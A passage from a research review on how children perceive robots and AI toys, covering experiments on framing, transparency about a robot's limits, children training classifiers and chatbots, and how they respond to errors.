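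The researchers did find differences in where the children looked. While viewing the pictures, children in the machine condition looked at the robot 46% of the time, compared with 34% in the social condition. During the robot's last full turn in the sorting game, the figures were 20% and 49% respectively. Kory Westlund and colleagues suggest that the "machine" drew more attention at first because it seemed more novel, and that the "friend" drew more later because people look at those they are talking with. Both explanations are possible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. They had also compared speech, smiles, laughter and politeness at several stages of the session and found no difference. With so many comparisons, one or two are likely to look significant by chance.

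In the social condition, 55% of parents remarked, unprompted, that their child was less shy or more talkative than usual, while no parent in the machine condition did. In the recordings, however, children in the social condition did not talk more than the others. If anything, the machine group talked more, because of one very chatty child.

In a pilot by Kory and Kleinberger that the children's study drew on, adults who heard a similar social introduction judged the robot more intelligent and more interested in the task, and they talked to it more. Kory and Kleinberger nevertheless said in their presentation that the framing "did not change much". This adult-only pilot is the only one of these experiments in which a friendly description made a robot seem cleverer.

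The children's answers did not change, perhaps because the adult's introduction lasted only a few sentences and Tega then spent the session chatting and taking turns with the child, whichever introduction the child had heard. A label may matter little once the robot acts like a friend. A generative toy always has this advantage over a label, because its character prompt influences every reply.

### Telling children what a robot lacks

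Van Straten, Peter and colleagues in Amsterdam tried a much stronger form of framing in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020). The study included 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9, with 72 in each condition. Each child spent about 12 minutes with a NAO robot that made small talk, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside them and interrupted 14 times.

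In the transparent condition, the experimenter used these interruptions to explain what NAO could not do. When NAO asked about the child's favourite colour, for example, she said that robots don't have favourite things. She also said that NAO couldn't be happy or sad or think on its own, and wouldn't care if it lost a game. In the control condition, she talked about unrelated subjects for about as long, such as how many colours there are or what creatures appear in fairy tales. NAO said the same things to both groups.

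The experimenter also demonstrated NAO's limits. When NAO asked whether the child preferred fries or pancakes, she told the child to answer "pizza". NAO could not respond properly because its computer held only sentences about fries and pancakes. Later she turned NAO to face the other way, and it kept talking and pointing as if the child were still in front of it.

The children then rated statements from 1 ("does not apply at all") to 5 ("applies completely"). The average ratings were:

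| What the statements covered | Control | Transparent | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAO is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | Yes |
| NAO thinks, chooses, has emotions and knows it is a robot | 3.53 | 1.60 | Yes |
| NAO is like a person (items based on Godspeed) | 3.53 | 2.22 | Yes |
| Talking to NAO felt like talking to a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | Yes |
| NAO is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 | Yes |
| Closeness: NAO is a friend | 3.89 | 3.75 | No |
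| Trust: NAO is honest and can keep a secret | 4.33 | 3.89 | Yes |

The study had no separate scale for intelligence. The closest item, "Nao can think for itself", was in the group of statements whose score fell most, from 3.53 to 1.60. Part of that drop may be children repeating the experimenter, who had just told them in almost the same words that robots can't think on their own. Van Straten and colleagues recognised this problem and used the Godspeed items as a check. Those ratings also fell, but one of the items asked whether NAO is like a machine, which the experimenter had also told the children.

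The children saw NAO as more than a machine. On a nine-point scale from "human" (1) to "machine" (9), the transparent group placed it at 6.0 and the control group at 5.0. Even after 14 reminders, talking to NAO felt fairly similar to talking to a person.

These explanations worked when the "machine" introduction in Boston did not, and Van Straten and colleagues think the difference lies in the content. Earlier studies had told children that a robot was a machine or shown them how it worked, but children can accept that people built a robot and still believe that it thinks. The Amsterdam experimenter told children directly that the robot does not think. The researchers add that five-point scales can detect changes that yes-no questions miss. But the Dutch children were also older than most of those in Boston, the sample was more than six times as large, and 14 interruptions with demonstrations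 are a much stronger intervention than one introduction. No experiment has tested these possibilities separately.

The pizza demonstration would not work on a generative toy, because a language model can reply to "pizza". An adult who wanted to show a child the limits of such a toy would need to find different failures. Some of the experimenter's script would also be inaccurate, such as the claim that a robot can say only what someone has put in its computer.

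### Closeness and trust

Children in the transparent condition trusted NAO less but felt about as close to it. Trust here means believing that the robot is honest and well-meaning, not that its answers are correct. The children's trust was still high, at 3.89 out of 5. Van Straten and colleagues suggest two explanations for the lower trust. The children may have seen NAO as less honest and well-meaning in general, or they may have felt that it had kept quiet about what the experimenter revealed.

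Based on the result on closeness, van Straten argued that children may regard robots as potential friends whatever they know about the technology, so it may be possible to gain the benefits of such relationships without deceiving children (University of Amsterdam, *Children and robots future friends*, 2021). *Transparent robots* (2023) complicates this conclusion. In that study, 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot, which told some of them that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. Those children felt less close to the robot and trusted it less, partly because they saw it as less human-like.

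A further experiment by van Straten, Peter and Kühne found effects in the opposite direction. Some of the 168 children, aged 7 to 10, could see that a person was controlling the robot, and some heard the robot describe itself. Seeing the operator made the robot seem less autonomous and less human-like, and the self-description made it seem less similar to the child. Neither affected how close the children felt to the robot or how much they trusted it.

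Closeness fell in one of the three experiments and trust in two. The speaker may matter, since children could react differently when a new friend says it has no feelings than when an adult says so. Sample size may also matter. The 2020 study aimed for enough children to detect a medium-sized effect, so the slight dip in closeness it found, 0.14 points, could have been a small but real decline. All three experiments measured feelings after a single meeting, and none included a child under 7.

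### Which features have experimental support

An adult can make a robot seem less able to think by explaining and demonstrating what it can't do. This is the best-supported effect on perceived intelligence or anything close to it. The evidence comes from eight- and nine-year-olds who met a robot that spoke prepared lines.

Experiments suggest that a robot's body affects impressions other than cleverness. Children aged eight and over show more moral concern for a physical robot than for a virtual one, and seven- and nine-year-olds attribute more mental states to a more human-looking robot. The evidence that speech matters comes from research on generative AI and is about whether the AI seems to have a mind. A livelier tone of voice made no difference to young children in the one experiment that varied it. Calling a robot a friend made adults see it as more intelligent, but 22 young children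 did not see it as measurably more able to think.

Children seem to judge how clever a device is by what it knows. The evidence for this comes from their own remarks, but it is still the most convincing explanation of what they mean by "smart", because children in Massachusetts and Scotland independently gave the same reason and some of them tested devices on that basis. There is much weaker evidence that eyes and movement make a robot seem clever. The children who admired Cozmo's eyes were talking about its feelings, and most of the children who rated Cozmo did not think it was smarter than they were.

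## Does training a robot change what a child thinks of it?

Children who build or train a robot's behaviour tend to explain that behaviour more mechanically, but they do not reliably stop seeing the robot as like a person, and some come to think it is cleverer. Children who train a robot learn how it arrives at an answer, but they can still hold very different views about whether it has a mind.

None of the studies compared children who trained a robot with similar children who only played with one, so the effect of training is hard to separate from the effect of spending time with a robot.

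### Three lessons with PopBots

In *A is for Artificial Intelligence*, Williams, Park and Breazeal (2019) worked with 80 children aged 4 to 6 in five Boston-area preschool classrooms. The children built robots from LEGO, motors and a smartphone that talked to them. They then taught the robots with a tablet app that used pictures, so the children didn't need to read. The three activities each lasted 10 to 15 minutes.

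In rock, paper, scissors, the child entered the rules and played against the robot, which tracked the child's moves. When the robot calculated that one move was more likely than chance (one in three), it announced its guess and played the move that would beat it. In the music activity, the child chose a speed and a chord pattern for emotions such as "happy" and "sad", played a tune, and heard the robot's altered version. The third activity, about food, shows most clearly how a machine learns from examples.

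### Why the robot calls chocolate healthy

The robot had a database of 20 foods, with each food's name, colours, food groups, and calories and sugar per 100 grams. It had no information about which foods were healthy, so the child supplied this by dragging pictures of foods into a "good" box or a "bad" box.

Suppose a child puts strawberries and tomatoes in the "good" box and does nothing else. These two foods are now the robot's training set, which means the examples it learns from. The child then touches the picture of chocolate. The robot compares chocolate with the foods in the training set, finds the most similar one, and copies its label:

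label of new food = label of the most similar food in the training set

Strawberries and tomatoes are both "good", so the robot puts chocolate in the "good" group whichever one chocolate is closer to. With only good examples, it will call every food good, however sugary. If the child now adds ice cream to the "bad" box, the robot will probably call chocolate bad, since the two foods are fairly similar in sugar and calories.

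A child can use the same procedure to teach the robot something false just as easily. If the child labels ice cream good and bananas bad, the robot puts corn in the bad group because corn resembles bananas.

### How much the children understood

Williams and colleagues tested the children after each activity, with ten multiple-choice questions in all. The median score was 70% and the average was 66.8%. Seven questions had two possible answers and three had three, so guessing would score about 45% on average. The children scored well above that on the game (71.8%) and the foods (71.5%). On music they averaged 51.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so there is little sign that they understood that activity.

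The corn question was one of the easier ones, with 85.5% of answers correct. The food questions averaged 71.5%, so the other two, one of them about chocolate, must have averaged about 65%. Many preschoolers could therefore follow the robot's reasoning to a conclusion they knew was wrong, although a child could also have got the corn question right by noticing that corn and bananas are both yellow.

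The researchers believe the activities also improved the children's theory of mind. Before the lessons, 39 children failed a standard question about where a boy with a mistaken belief would look for his mittens. Later, 28 of them answered correctly when told that the robot expected Sally to play paper in rock-paper-scissors and asked what the robot would play to beat her. But a child could answer this just by knowing that scissors beat paper. The children did not retake the original test, so the study does not show that their theory of mind improved.

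### Before and after the lessons

The children answered five questions about robots before the first activity and again after the last one, using the monster game.

| Opinion about robots | Before the activities | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robots always follow the rules | 3% disagreed | Many stopped agreeing (p = 0.039) |
| Robots are smarter than I am | 62% were unsure | No significant change |
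| Robots can learn new things | 66% agreed | 75% agreed, not a significant change |
| Robots are like people, not toys | 60% were unsure | No significant change |
| Robots are more like children than adults | 10% disagreed | Many moved towards "adults" (p = 0.001) |

Only two of the five answers changed significantly. Researchers who test five questions at once often require a p-value below 0.01 as a precaution, and only the change towards "adults" meets that standard. Across the whole group, then, the activities had no measurable effect on whether children thought robots were smarter than themselves or more like people than toys.

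Williams and colleagues think the music activity persuaded many children that robots do not always follow rules. They chose it partly to show that robots can be creative in their own way, so the children may simply have learned the intended lesson. That lesson was slightly misleading, because the robot was following rules the whole time, altering each tune within limits the child had set.

The findings that attracted the most interest come from comparing groups of children after the activities:

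| Group | Were robots smarter than they were? | Were robots like toys or people? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-kindergarten, ages 4–5 | More than half said yes | 80% said toys |
| Kindergarten, ages 5–6 | 16% said yes | 15% said toys |
| Lowest-scoring quarter on the test | 58% said robots were not as smart | 53% said toys |
| Highest-scoring quarter on the test | No percentage in the text | 73% said people |

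The researchers conclude that younger children "came to see" robots as toys smarter than themselves, while older children saw them more as people who were less smart. The differences between the age groups are large and statistically significant, but it is less clear that the activities caused them. All the four-year-olds had said that robots were like toys before the activities began. More than half of the pre-kindergarten children were in a single private-school classroom, and the children worked in groups, so some of the apparent age difference may come from classmates sharing opinions.

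The five questions were about robots in general, and children did not always take that to mean the robot on the table. After finishing the activities, a six-year-old called Jane said that such robots were just toys and that "the only real robots are in movies." Another child was thinking of a robot-shaped climbing frame.

### Understanding a robot and seeing it as a person

In the PopBots results, the children who understood the robot best were the most likely to compare it to a person. According to the paper's abstract, these children also thought robots were smarter than they were. These results do not fit the hope that children will stop treating a machine as a person once they understand how it works.

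The link between high scores and "people" is statistically strong (p = 0.001), but each quarter contained only about 20 children. For intelligence, the only significance test reported in the text is for the low scorers, and its result is just short of significant (p = 0.059). The results for age and for test scores are also inconsistent. Older children scored slightly higher on the test and, like the high scorers, tended to compare robots to people, but few of them thought robots were smarter than themselves.

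The low scorers may not be a fair comparison group either. They averaged 46.5%, which is about what guessing would produce. Some may have had trouble with the test questions because of their age, attention or English. At two of the schools, 33% and 48% of the pupils were still learning English. The same difficulties may have affected their answers to the questionnaire about robots.

If the pattern is real, how the children learned could explain it. Williams and colleagues deliberately taught each algorithm as something going on in the robot's "mind", and tested children on what the robot "thinks" Sally will play and which group it will "think" chocolate belongs to. Children who did well had practised taking the robot's point of view, and the robot talked to them throughout. The Amsterdam experimenter instead told children that NAO could not think, and their ratings of its mental abilities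 fell. Children's views of a robot may therefore depend more on what an adult says about its mind than on how much they learn about how it works.

Children who answered "people" may have meant only that the robot can learn, not that it has feelings. They had just taught it to sort foods, and most toys cannot learn. The only other choices were toys and a neutral middle.

### Behaviour that children built and behaviour that they watched

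Two earlier papers describe how children explained a robot rather than how they classified it. Both cover the same six children, aged about five and a half to six and a quarter, at a school in Israel. Each child had five weekly sessions of 30 to 45 minutes with an interviewer and a LEGO robot that had light and touch sensors. In most sessions, the child first watched the robot and explained its behaviour. The interviewer then went through the program behind that behaviour, and the child built a new program by dragging arrows into boxes. To steer the robot around obstacles, for example, the child had to choose what it did when its touch sensor was pressed and when it was not.

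Levy and Mioduser (2007), in *Does it "want" or "was it programmed to..."?*, analysed how the children explained the behaviours they watched. In the easiest task, the robot followed a flashlight out of a cave, and three of the five children with usable recordings gave a purely mechanical explanation. In the next task, it travelled around the edge of a sheet of white paper on a dark rug. This involved two rules, go forward on light and turn on dark, and all five children mentioned what the robot wanted, knew or feared. One girl, Naomi, said "he doesn't want to see the rug."

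Levy and Mioduser suggest that children use psychological language as a shorthand when they cannot work out the robot's rules. One remark about what the robot wants can summarise several rules. Purely psychological explanations became less common in the later weeks, even though the tasks became harder. The researchers attribute this to the children's growing experience of programming.

A few questions from an adult had a similar effect. When the interviewer asked about specific details, such as what the robot did on the rug, 19 of 22 descriptions were purely mechanical and none was purely psychological. Naomi switched between the two kinds of language within a minute or so. She knew that the robot turned when it reached the rug, but she also said that it didn't want to see the rug. Such remarks are poor evidence of what a child thinks a robot is.

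*Making Sense by Building Sense* (Mioduser and Levy, 2010) compared how children explained robot behaviours they had built with how they explained behaviours they had only watched. As the tasks became harder, the children explained the built behaviours more mechanically and the watched behaviours less mechanically. In the hardest task, 83% of the explanations of built behaviours were general rules, compared with 14% for watched behaviours. Three children who often mixed mechanical and non-mechanical language when explaining watched behaviours used mainly mechanical language for those they had built.

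This research used only one robot, and the children described it differently depending on which of its behaviours they were explaining. Williams and colleagues cite the research as evidence that children return to psychological language for robots they have not programmed, but the mechanical view did not carry over even to the same robot doing something new. A child who has taught a toy to sort foods may still say that it "wants" to chat.

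The researchers acknowledge the limits of studying only six children. The children always watched before they built, so they had more practice by the time they explained their own constructions. They had also just heard the interviewer explain a program, which gave them the right vocabulary.

Kuperman and Mioduser (2012), in *Kindergarten Children's Perceptions of "Anthropomorphic Artifacts" with Adaptive Behavior*, found the same pattern with ten other children, whose kindergarten already taught technology. The researchers counted statements that used human-like language, such as "decides to turn". These made up 50% of what the children said about behaviours they watched and 34% of what they said about behaviours they built. In the hardest task the gap was wider, at 64% and 30%. (The paper's text gives an overall figure of 16% for human-like language, but its tables add up to 36%.)

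Even while programming, the children described the robot in human-like terms in a third of their statements. Some of this was plainly a manner of speaking. One child said, "I have left the maze", and then explained that the robot had left because the child had directed it. Hebrew also has no neutral pronoun like "it", so the children had to call the robot "he" whatever they thought of it.

### Drawing robots after five months

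Short lessons may not be enough to change how children imagine robots. For *Moving Beyond Stereotypes*, Bakala, Pires and colleagues (2025) ran 15 sessions over five months with 30 kindergarten children in Montevideo, Uruguay. The children used five kinds of programmable robot, including one that followed lines on paper, one that reacted to coloured patches on the floor, and one that looked like a mouse and had buttons on its back. They drew and described an imaginary robot before the first session and after the last.

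Of the 24 children who drew a robot both before and after the sessions, 19 drew a human-like one before and 6 did so after. In the later drawings, more of the robots were animals or machines, and two were plants. Thirteen of the earlier robots were male or female, compared with one of the later ones. The number of children who included buttons or a remote control rose from four to nine.

These are large changes, and the shift away from human-like shapes is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Bakala and colleagues argue that they did not need a control group because children in many countries have drawn human-like robots for decades, so something must have changed that. This is a reasonable argument that the sessions mattered, but it does not show that programming was the reason. None of the five robots was human-like, so the children may have drawn new shapes simply because they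 had spent months with robots like the mouse. The researchers also cite a study in which kindergarten children only watched demonstrations of real robots, and their ideas changed in the same direction, though less.

A drawing also shows how a child thinks a robot looks, which is different from what the child thinks it can feel. Some robots in the later drawings still gave hugs. One child said a robot with laser eyes had no job and was there for other people to take care of.

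### Teenagers who programmed Alexa

Programming a device can make it seem more intelligent. For *Alexa, Can I Program You?* (2021), Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng taught 47 students aged 11 to 18 to build their own Alexa programs. The students came from American schools with many low-income families and met online for two and a half hours a day over five days. They made Alexa respond to greetings and do multiplication, learned the difference between fixed rules and machine learning, and finished with projects of their own, such as a "Meme Maker".

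The students rated Alexa from 1 to 7 on several qualities at the start of the second day and at the end of the course. They also rated how close they felt to it. The average rating for "intelligent" rose from 5.6 to 6.0 and closeness rose from 3.0 to 3.5. Both changes are small, but they remain statistically significant after correcting for the survey's eight questions (p = 0.003 for each). The researchers had expected Alexa to seem less intelligent and less like a person once the students knew how it worked. There was no significant change in how friendly, alive, safe, trustworthy or human-like Alexa seemed, or in whether it seemed smarter than the student.

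Van Brummelen and colleagues suggest that the students respected Alexa more because they found out how complicated it was. They may have felt closer to it because they saw that it depended on their work. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. Twelve of the students also received a free smart speaker, and a week of enjoyable lessons might improve anyone's opinion of the device.

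The rise in perceived intelligence is not necessarily a mistake. Getting a machine to handle even one spoken request is difficult, and a student who has tried it has good reason to be impressed. Alexa also seemed no more alive to these students at the end of the week than at the beginning. But they were nearly 15 on average, and a five-year-old may not separate intelligence from being alive so easily.

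### The Cognimates workshops

Cognimates is a website where children can train their own programs and connect them to devices such as Alexa and Cozmo. Its developer introduced it in a thesis, *Growing up with AI* (Druga, 2018), which covers 107 children aged 7 to 14 from four countries. In one activity, children type at least five funny messages and five serious ones. The program learns to sort new messages the same way, and a character or robot reacts happily to those it labels funny.

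Druga and Ko (2021), in *How do children's perceptions of machine intelligence change*, followed 52 children aged 7 to 12 who used Cognimates in after-school programmes in Massachusetts over four weeks. By the end, the children were more sceptical of some of the devices' abilities and gave more credit to the people who programmed them. According to a review by Bakala and colleagues, fewer children said the devices were friendly or would remember them. Druga and Ko's study is the clearest evidence that training a device can make school-age children see it as less like a person. However, some children missed the final session, and those who came back may have been more interested than those who didn't. Snow also prevented the researchers from repeating the questions at one of the four sites.

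The workshops that Druga and colleagues held in the United States, Germany, Denmark and Sweden, which are sometimes treated as further evidence, lasted only one and a half to two hours. The published comparisons are mostly between places, not between children's answers before and after the workshops. The workshops probably also overlap with the later study, since three of the sites closely match its descriptions (a bilingual public school, a community centre in a former church and a private school in Cambridge, Massachusetts).

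The children's comments in these workshops are more useful than the percentages. Children at the community centre still called the devices smarter than themselves after programming them, but they gave new reasons. Jordan, aged 11, said that Alexa was smart "because she was programmed to be smart." In Berlin, eight-year-old Yael thought Cozmo had feelings because its makers had "programmed a lot of emotions." These children had learned that people determine what a device does, but they took this as an explanation of its intelligence or feelings, not as a reason to doubt them.

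Some younger children saw programming as part of a relationship with the device. Seven- and eight-year-olds in Denmark said that, after they had programmed Alexa, it "likes and cares about us more now". In Massachusetts, other children worried that Cozmo might be upset because they were controlling it. If four- and five-year-olds think the same way, training a toy could make them feel more attached to it or more responsible for it.

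### Trust and perceived safety

There is little evidence that training a device changes how much children trust it. The teenagers' ratings of Alexa's trustworthiness did not change significantly, and the PopBots questionnaire did not include trust. Knowing that robots are programmed can even be a reason to trust them. Pupils at the private school in Cambridge told Druga and colleagues that robots were more truthful because they are "supposed to be programmed to tell the truth." The Swedish children had also programmed the devices, but hardly any of them thought the devices were truthful. Children who know that people write a robot's instructions still have to decide whether those people are honest and competent.

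Van Brummelen and colleagues asked students to rate the statement "Alexa is safe". The average rating was 5.4 out of 7 before most of the lessons and did not change significantly afterwards. The statement is vague, since "safe" could refer to privacy, physical harm or feeling at ease. Students who rated Alexa as safe also tended to rate it as trustworthy, so they may have been expressing one general opinion in both answers.

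None of the studies of preschoolers measured how safe the children felt. Williams and colleagues asked about rules, intelligence and similarity to people, the Israeli researchers analysed explanations, and Bakala and colleagues analysed drawings. The buttons and remote controls that the Uruguayan children drew might mean that they felt more in charge of robots, but nobody asked whether this made robots less frightening.

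Older children's remarks suggest that learning more about a device can make it seem either safer or more dangerous. At the bilingual school, children felt intimidated by how much information they thought the devices held, but were reassured that some could not move. In Denmark, some girls thought Cozmo was innocent until they noticed its small camera. Bella, aged 8, then decided that the camera was "a great spy cam" and that the robot was "actually evil".

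## What do children do when a device they have taught gets things wrong?

Children usually try to fix the mistake. Children who trained a device with pictures take new pictures, often after discarding the old ones. Children who described a character for a chatbot mostly correct the character in conversation and seldom change the description.

### How a child's pictures cause the errors

Teachable Machine is a Google website where anyone can train a model to sort webcam images. Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children*, watched 14 children aged 7 to 13 use it at the University of Maryland. Each child chose up to three things for the model to tell apart, mostly folded-paper shapes, and held each one in front of the camera to give the model examples. The children then tested their models, swapped with a partner and presented their work to the group.

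The website uses a neural network that engineers had already trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. The network turns each of the child's pictures into a list of numbers describing its colours, edges and shapes, and pictures that look alike get similar lists. When something new appears on camera, the program makes a list for it and picks the group whose examples have the most similar lists. It also displays a confidence score for each group.

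In the PopBots food game, adults chose which facts about a food the robot would compare. Teachable Machine compares everything in the frame, including things the child never meant to teach. Kevin, aged 13, wore a blue coat while training it to recognize a blue paper ghost, and afterwards the coat alone could trigger the "ghost" group. Alan, aged 11, trained his classifier while a girl in a tie-dye shirt sat behind him, and its confidence later jumped to 100% when someone appeared in the background.

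Swapping partners exposed many of these problems. John, aged 8, had included his own face in his pictures, and the classifier became unreliable when an adult tried it. He solved this by covering the camera completely with coloured stickers, which blocked out faces and the background. His new classifier worked, but it could only distinguish colours.

### Whether children blamed the examples or the machine

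Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues did not count how many children blamed each, but the children's remarks include both. Ben, aged 7, explained one mix-up by pointing out that the two shapes were both yellow. Sandy, aged 11, swapped a scarf and a pair of glasses with an adult, watched the scores change, and decided that the classifier "chooses one inanimate object for it to focus on". The program actually compares whole pictures, but she had noticed that things she never meant to teach could change its answer.

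Kevin saw the problem with his coat once an adult pointed it out. He bent out of the frame to take new pictures, but these showed more of the background, and the errors continued. He then blamed the light and wanted the app to "cancel" it. Penny, aged 11, thought the machine missed details such as the size of a hand, and suggested it zoom in. Three children waved their shapes during training. At least one of them, Caleb, thought the movement helped, although the program classifies each picture separately.

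When a classifier failed, the children usually deleted a group's pictures and started again. They did this a median of three times, and one eight-year-old did it 14 times. Only four children added pictures to an existing group. In earlier research that the paper cites, adults without training in machine learning preferred to use as much data as possible. Starting again has the advantage of removing bad pictures, which would remain if a child only added good ones. But it does not help a child who repeats the same mistake, as Kevin did over eight attempts.

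These counts are incomplete because the screen recordings of five children did not save properly. Other children might notice less, since these children belonged to a team that regularly tested new technology for the university, and adults sat with them and asked why the machine made mistakes.

Children from the same team gave different answers when they planned a machine on paper. In *Exploring AI Problem Formulation with Children via Teachable Machines*, Dwivedi, Elsayed-Ali and colleagues (2024) asked ten of them, aged 8 to 13, to invent a trainable machine and say how they would deal with its errors. All ten had used Teachable Machine before. Five said they would give their invention more examples, and two would start again. Adding examples is easier on paper than in front of a webcam, which may explain the difference.

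Some of the children expected no errors. Brian, aged 8, designed glasses that solve maths problems and insisted that "the glasses never make a mistake", underlining "never" on his drawing. He had already trained a classifier that could fail, but this had not taught him that machines in general can be wrong.

### Younger children and their own stuffed animals

Children below school age can make some of the same discoveries with help. *Learning machine learning with young children* (2023) followed 18 children aged 3 to 13, none of whom had used a computer before, as they used Teachable Machine in homes in Nigeria. Samal, aged 5, taught it to recognise his face, but it did not recognise his three-year-old brother. After several attempts, Samal explained that the output depended on what they had put in, and he got his brother to add pictures of himself. In another home, three children aged 6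 to 8 who were teaching it to recognise happy and sad faces concluded that it failed because they had given it too few examples.

Samal's mother had just spent about ten minutes explaining the program to the boys, so he did not work this out entirely on his own. The study relied on observation and interviews and did not test what the children understood. Even so, it suggests that a five-year-old can connect a machine's failure with missing examples.

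When the program recognised Enemona, a four-year-old, he told his mother that it had called out his name and "that means the computer knows me." She replied that he had taught it his name, and he asked whether he could teach it other things.

In the PlushPal project, eleven children aged 8 to 14 used a small computer board to train their own stuffed animals to respond to gestures such as walking or eating. The researchers suggested recording each gesture at least three times. Before the activity, 10% of the children could explain that machine learning means a person training a computer to detect something. Afterwards, 70% of those who answered could. The children still needed help to see how the number and similarity of their recordings affected accuracy.

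### The characters children made with ToyTalk

In ToyTalk, children describe a character for a familiar toy, but the system gives them no examples to check. Xiao and colleagues tried it with 76 children aged 7 to 9 in a summer programme at five schools in the south-eastern United States that receive federal funding for low-income pupils. In the first week, the children planned their characters on worksheets and learned that a language model predicts likely next words. In the second week, they typed or spoke their descriptions into ToyTalk, gave the toys the job of telling the story of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, and then tested them.

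The researchers could analyse the designs of 71 children. Nearly half had brought stuffed animals, and others brought vehicles, dolls, cartoon characters or objects such as a tennis ball. The most common role was helping and caring, with 29 children designing toys that would clean, help with homework or protect people. Another 16 wanted a companion who would comfort people or cheer them up, and 16 wanted a partner for games and adventures. Eight gave their toys powers such as flying or freezing time.

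When choosing their toys' personalities, 48 of the 71 children picked warm qualities such as kind or friendly, and 29 picked playful ones. Seventeen made their toys bold, and 11 made them shy or careful. Children rarely asked for intelligence or knowledge, which researchers have often asked them to judge in other devices. However, their worksheets included lists of suggested words, which may have steered them towards some qualities.

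The children's rules were mostly about how to treat people. Forty-one said the toy must not be rude, for example by swearing or bullying, and 27 said it must not hurt or upset anyone. A few told it to tell the truth or not to cheat. These rules varied much less from toy to toy than the abilities did.

### Testing the toys

The conversation records contain 2,539 messages from 68 children. Xiao and colleagues classed 1,541 of these (61%) as probes, meaning messages that checked, challenged or drew out something about the toy.

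| What children tested | Messages | Children | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and personality | 511 (33%) | 61 | "What is your special job?" |
| Knowledge and accuracy | 496 (32%) | 60 | "What is the largest dinosaur?" |
| Abilities and limits | 331 (21%) | 60 | "Can you eat fried worms?" |
| Memory | 141 (9%) | 36 | "What's my name?" |
| Feelings and friendship | 62 (4%) | 24 | "Do you like me?" |

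This definition is broad. A child who asks a toy about its favourite food may be testing whether it has a consistent personality or just making conversation, so the total probably overstates the amount of deliberate testing.

Some of the tests were clearly deliberate. Twenty-seven children told the toy something about itself, such as its name or age, and at least 13 of them soon checked whether it remembered. One child told the toy that it was called Mia and asked its name the next day, and it answered correctly. Others changed one detail at a time, asking for a story, then a spooky story, then a funny one.

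Nineteen children gave the toy false information to see whether it would agree. One said that the caterpillar had eaten two pears on Wednesday, and the toy replied that it had eaten them on Tuesday. A rule telling the toy to correct mistaken questions was then added to the child's settings, and the child repeated the false claim. Teachers had encouraged the class to check answers against the book and repeat questions, so the children did not invent all these methods themselves.

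### Correcting the toy instead of its settings

Xiao and colleagues found 58 episodes, involving 30 children, in which a toy did not behave as the child expected. In 36 of them it forgot something or contradicted its identity. In 12 it misunderstood, ignored or refused a request, in seven it got a fact wrong, and in three the problem concerned its abilities or limits. Children often responded in more than one way:

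| Response | Episodes (of 58) | Children (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, reminded or clarified | 48 | 25 |
| Repeated the request, argued or insisted | 30 | 21 |
| Tested the toy again | 17 | 14 |
| Changed the settings and tested again | 3 | 3 |
| Gave up or moved on | 5 | 5 |

The children's responses depended on the type of error. When a toy forgot its identity, they nearly always told it what it should have remembered. One child said "Your name is Will" and later asked the toy its name to see whether the correction had lasted. When a toy refused a request or misunderstood it, every child persisted in some way. One toy declined to make a child happy, and the child answered, "listen yes you can." Children retested the toys most often after factual errors, in six of the seven episodes.

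One of the three children who changed the settings had set the toy up to be a fisherman. The child asked, "Are you a fisherman?" and the toy said no. The child went back to the settings, rewrote the toy's purpose and asked, "What about now?" The toy still did not answer as expected, so the child rewrote the purpose again. The designers had hoped to support this cycle of testing and revising, but the child got little reward for it because the toy did not follow its new settings.

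The way the researchers identified mismatches may exaggerate how often children corrected the toy. They could count a child's complaint as evidence that the toy had done something unexpected, so they may have missed children who noticed a problem and said nothing. This probably doesn't explain why so few children changed the settings, because the researchers checked the settings records for each episode.

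A simpler explanation is that the children were already talking to the toy, so correcting it took only one more message. But a correction made in conversation was less likely to last than a change to the child's saved settings, which went into every prompt. ToyTalk sent the language model up to 12 recent messages and a summary of anything earlier, and the summary could leave out a name the child had mentioned. Children who kept repeating a name had little way of knowing that the settings were more reliable.

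### How far the ToyTalk results apply

ToyTalk ran on a small language model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. A larger model would probably stay in character better, and children might then see fewer contradictions, or different ones.

Instructors also planned some errors for the lesson on AI mistakes. They switched on a feature that changed details in the toys' replies, so that a caterpillar that had eaten three apples might have eaten five instead. The feature affected only children whose settings the software rated as vague or inconsistent, and it stopped when they saved a better version. It may have caused some of the 58 mismatches, especially those about facts. It may also have wrongly suggested to children that describing a character more clearly ensures that a language model gets its facts right.

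The children worked in classrooms, where teachers set many of the tasks, and talked to a website that showed a photograph of the toy. Xiao and colleagues analysed records of what the children wrote but did not interview them. They also did not measure the children's attitudes before and after the workshop, so the study cannot show whether designing a toy made it seem cleverer, more trustworthy or more alive.

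### Insight into the system, or a stronger sense of someone

Xiao and colleagues argue that children can treat a toy as an imagined character and investigate it as a machine at the same time. The messages support the claim that these children did both at once. It is harder to tell whether designing a character encourages more imagining or more investigating.

Designing a character helps a child notice when something goes wrong. A child who has written that a toy is a fisherman knows what the toy should say, whereas a child with a shop-bought toy has to discover its character first. But a child who notices an error may not understand its cause. Kevin's coat was visible in the pictures he had taken, but the ToyTalk children could not see the summary that had left out a name, or the other instructions in the prompt. *Learning Affects Trust* (2022) reports that in workshops for children and parents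 on how conversational programs work, children named training and testing as difficult ideas more often than parents did.

Training a language model may teach learners more about its errors than filling in a form about a toy's personality, because they see where the model's words come from. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026), 162 first-year university students in Finland trained a tiny model on texts they chose and watched its output change from random letters to something like sentences. The share who blamed training data for a model's strange answers rose from 13% to 38%. Mistaken explanations, such as a failed web search, fell from 37 mentions to 10. The study had no comparison group, and what works for university students may not work for seven-year-olds.

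Designing a character may also make a toy seem more like a person. According to *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, human-like personas and supportive, friendly behaviour are among the features that lead children to see chatbots as human. The ToyTalk children chose much the same features for their toys. Xiao and colleagues cite research in which young children valued things they had made more than equivalent things made by others, so a child may care more about a character they have written.

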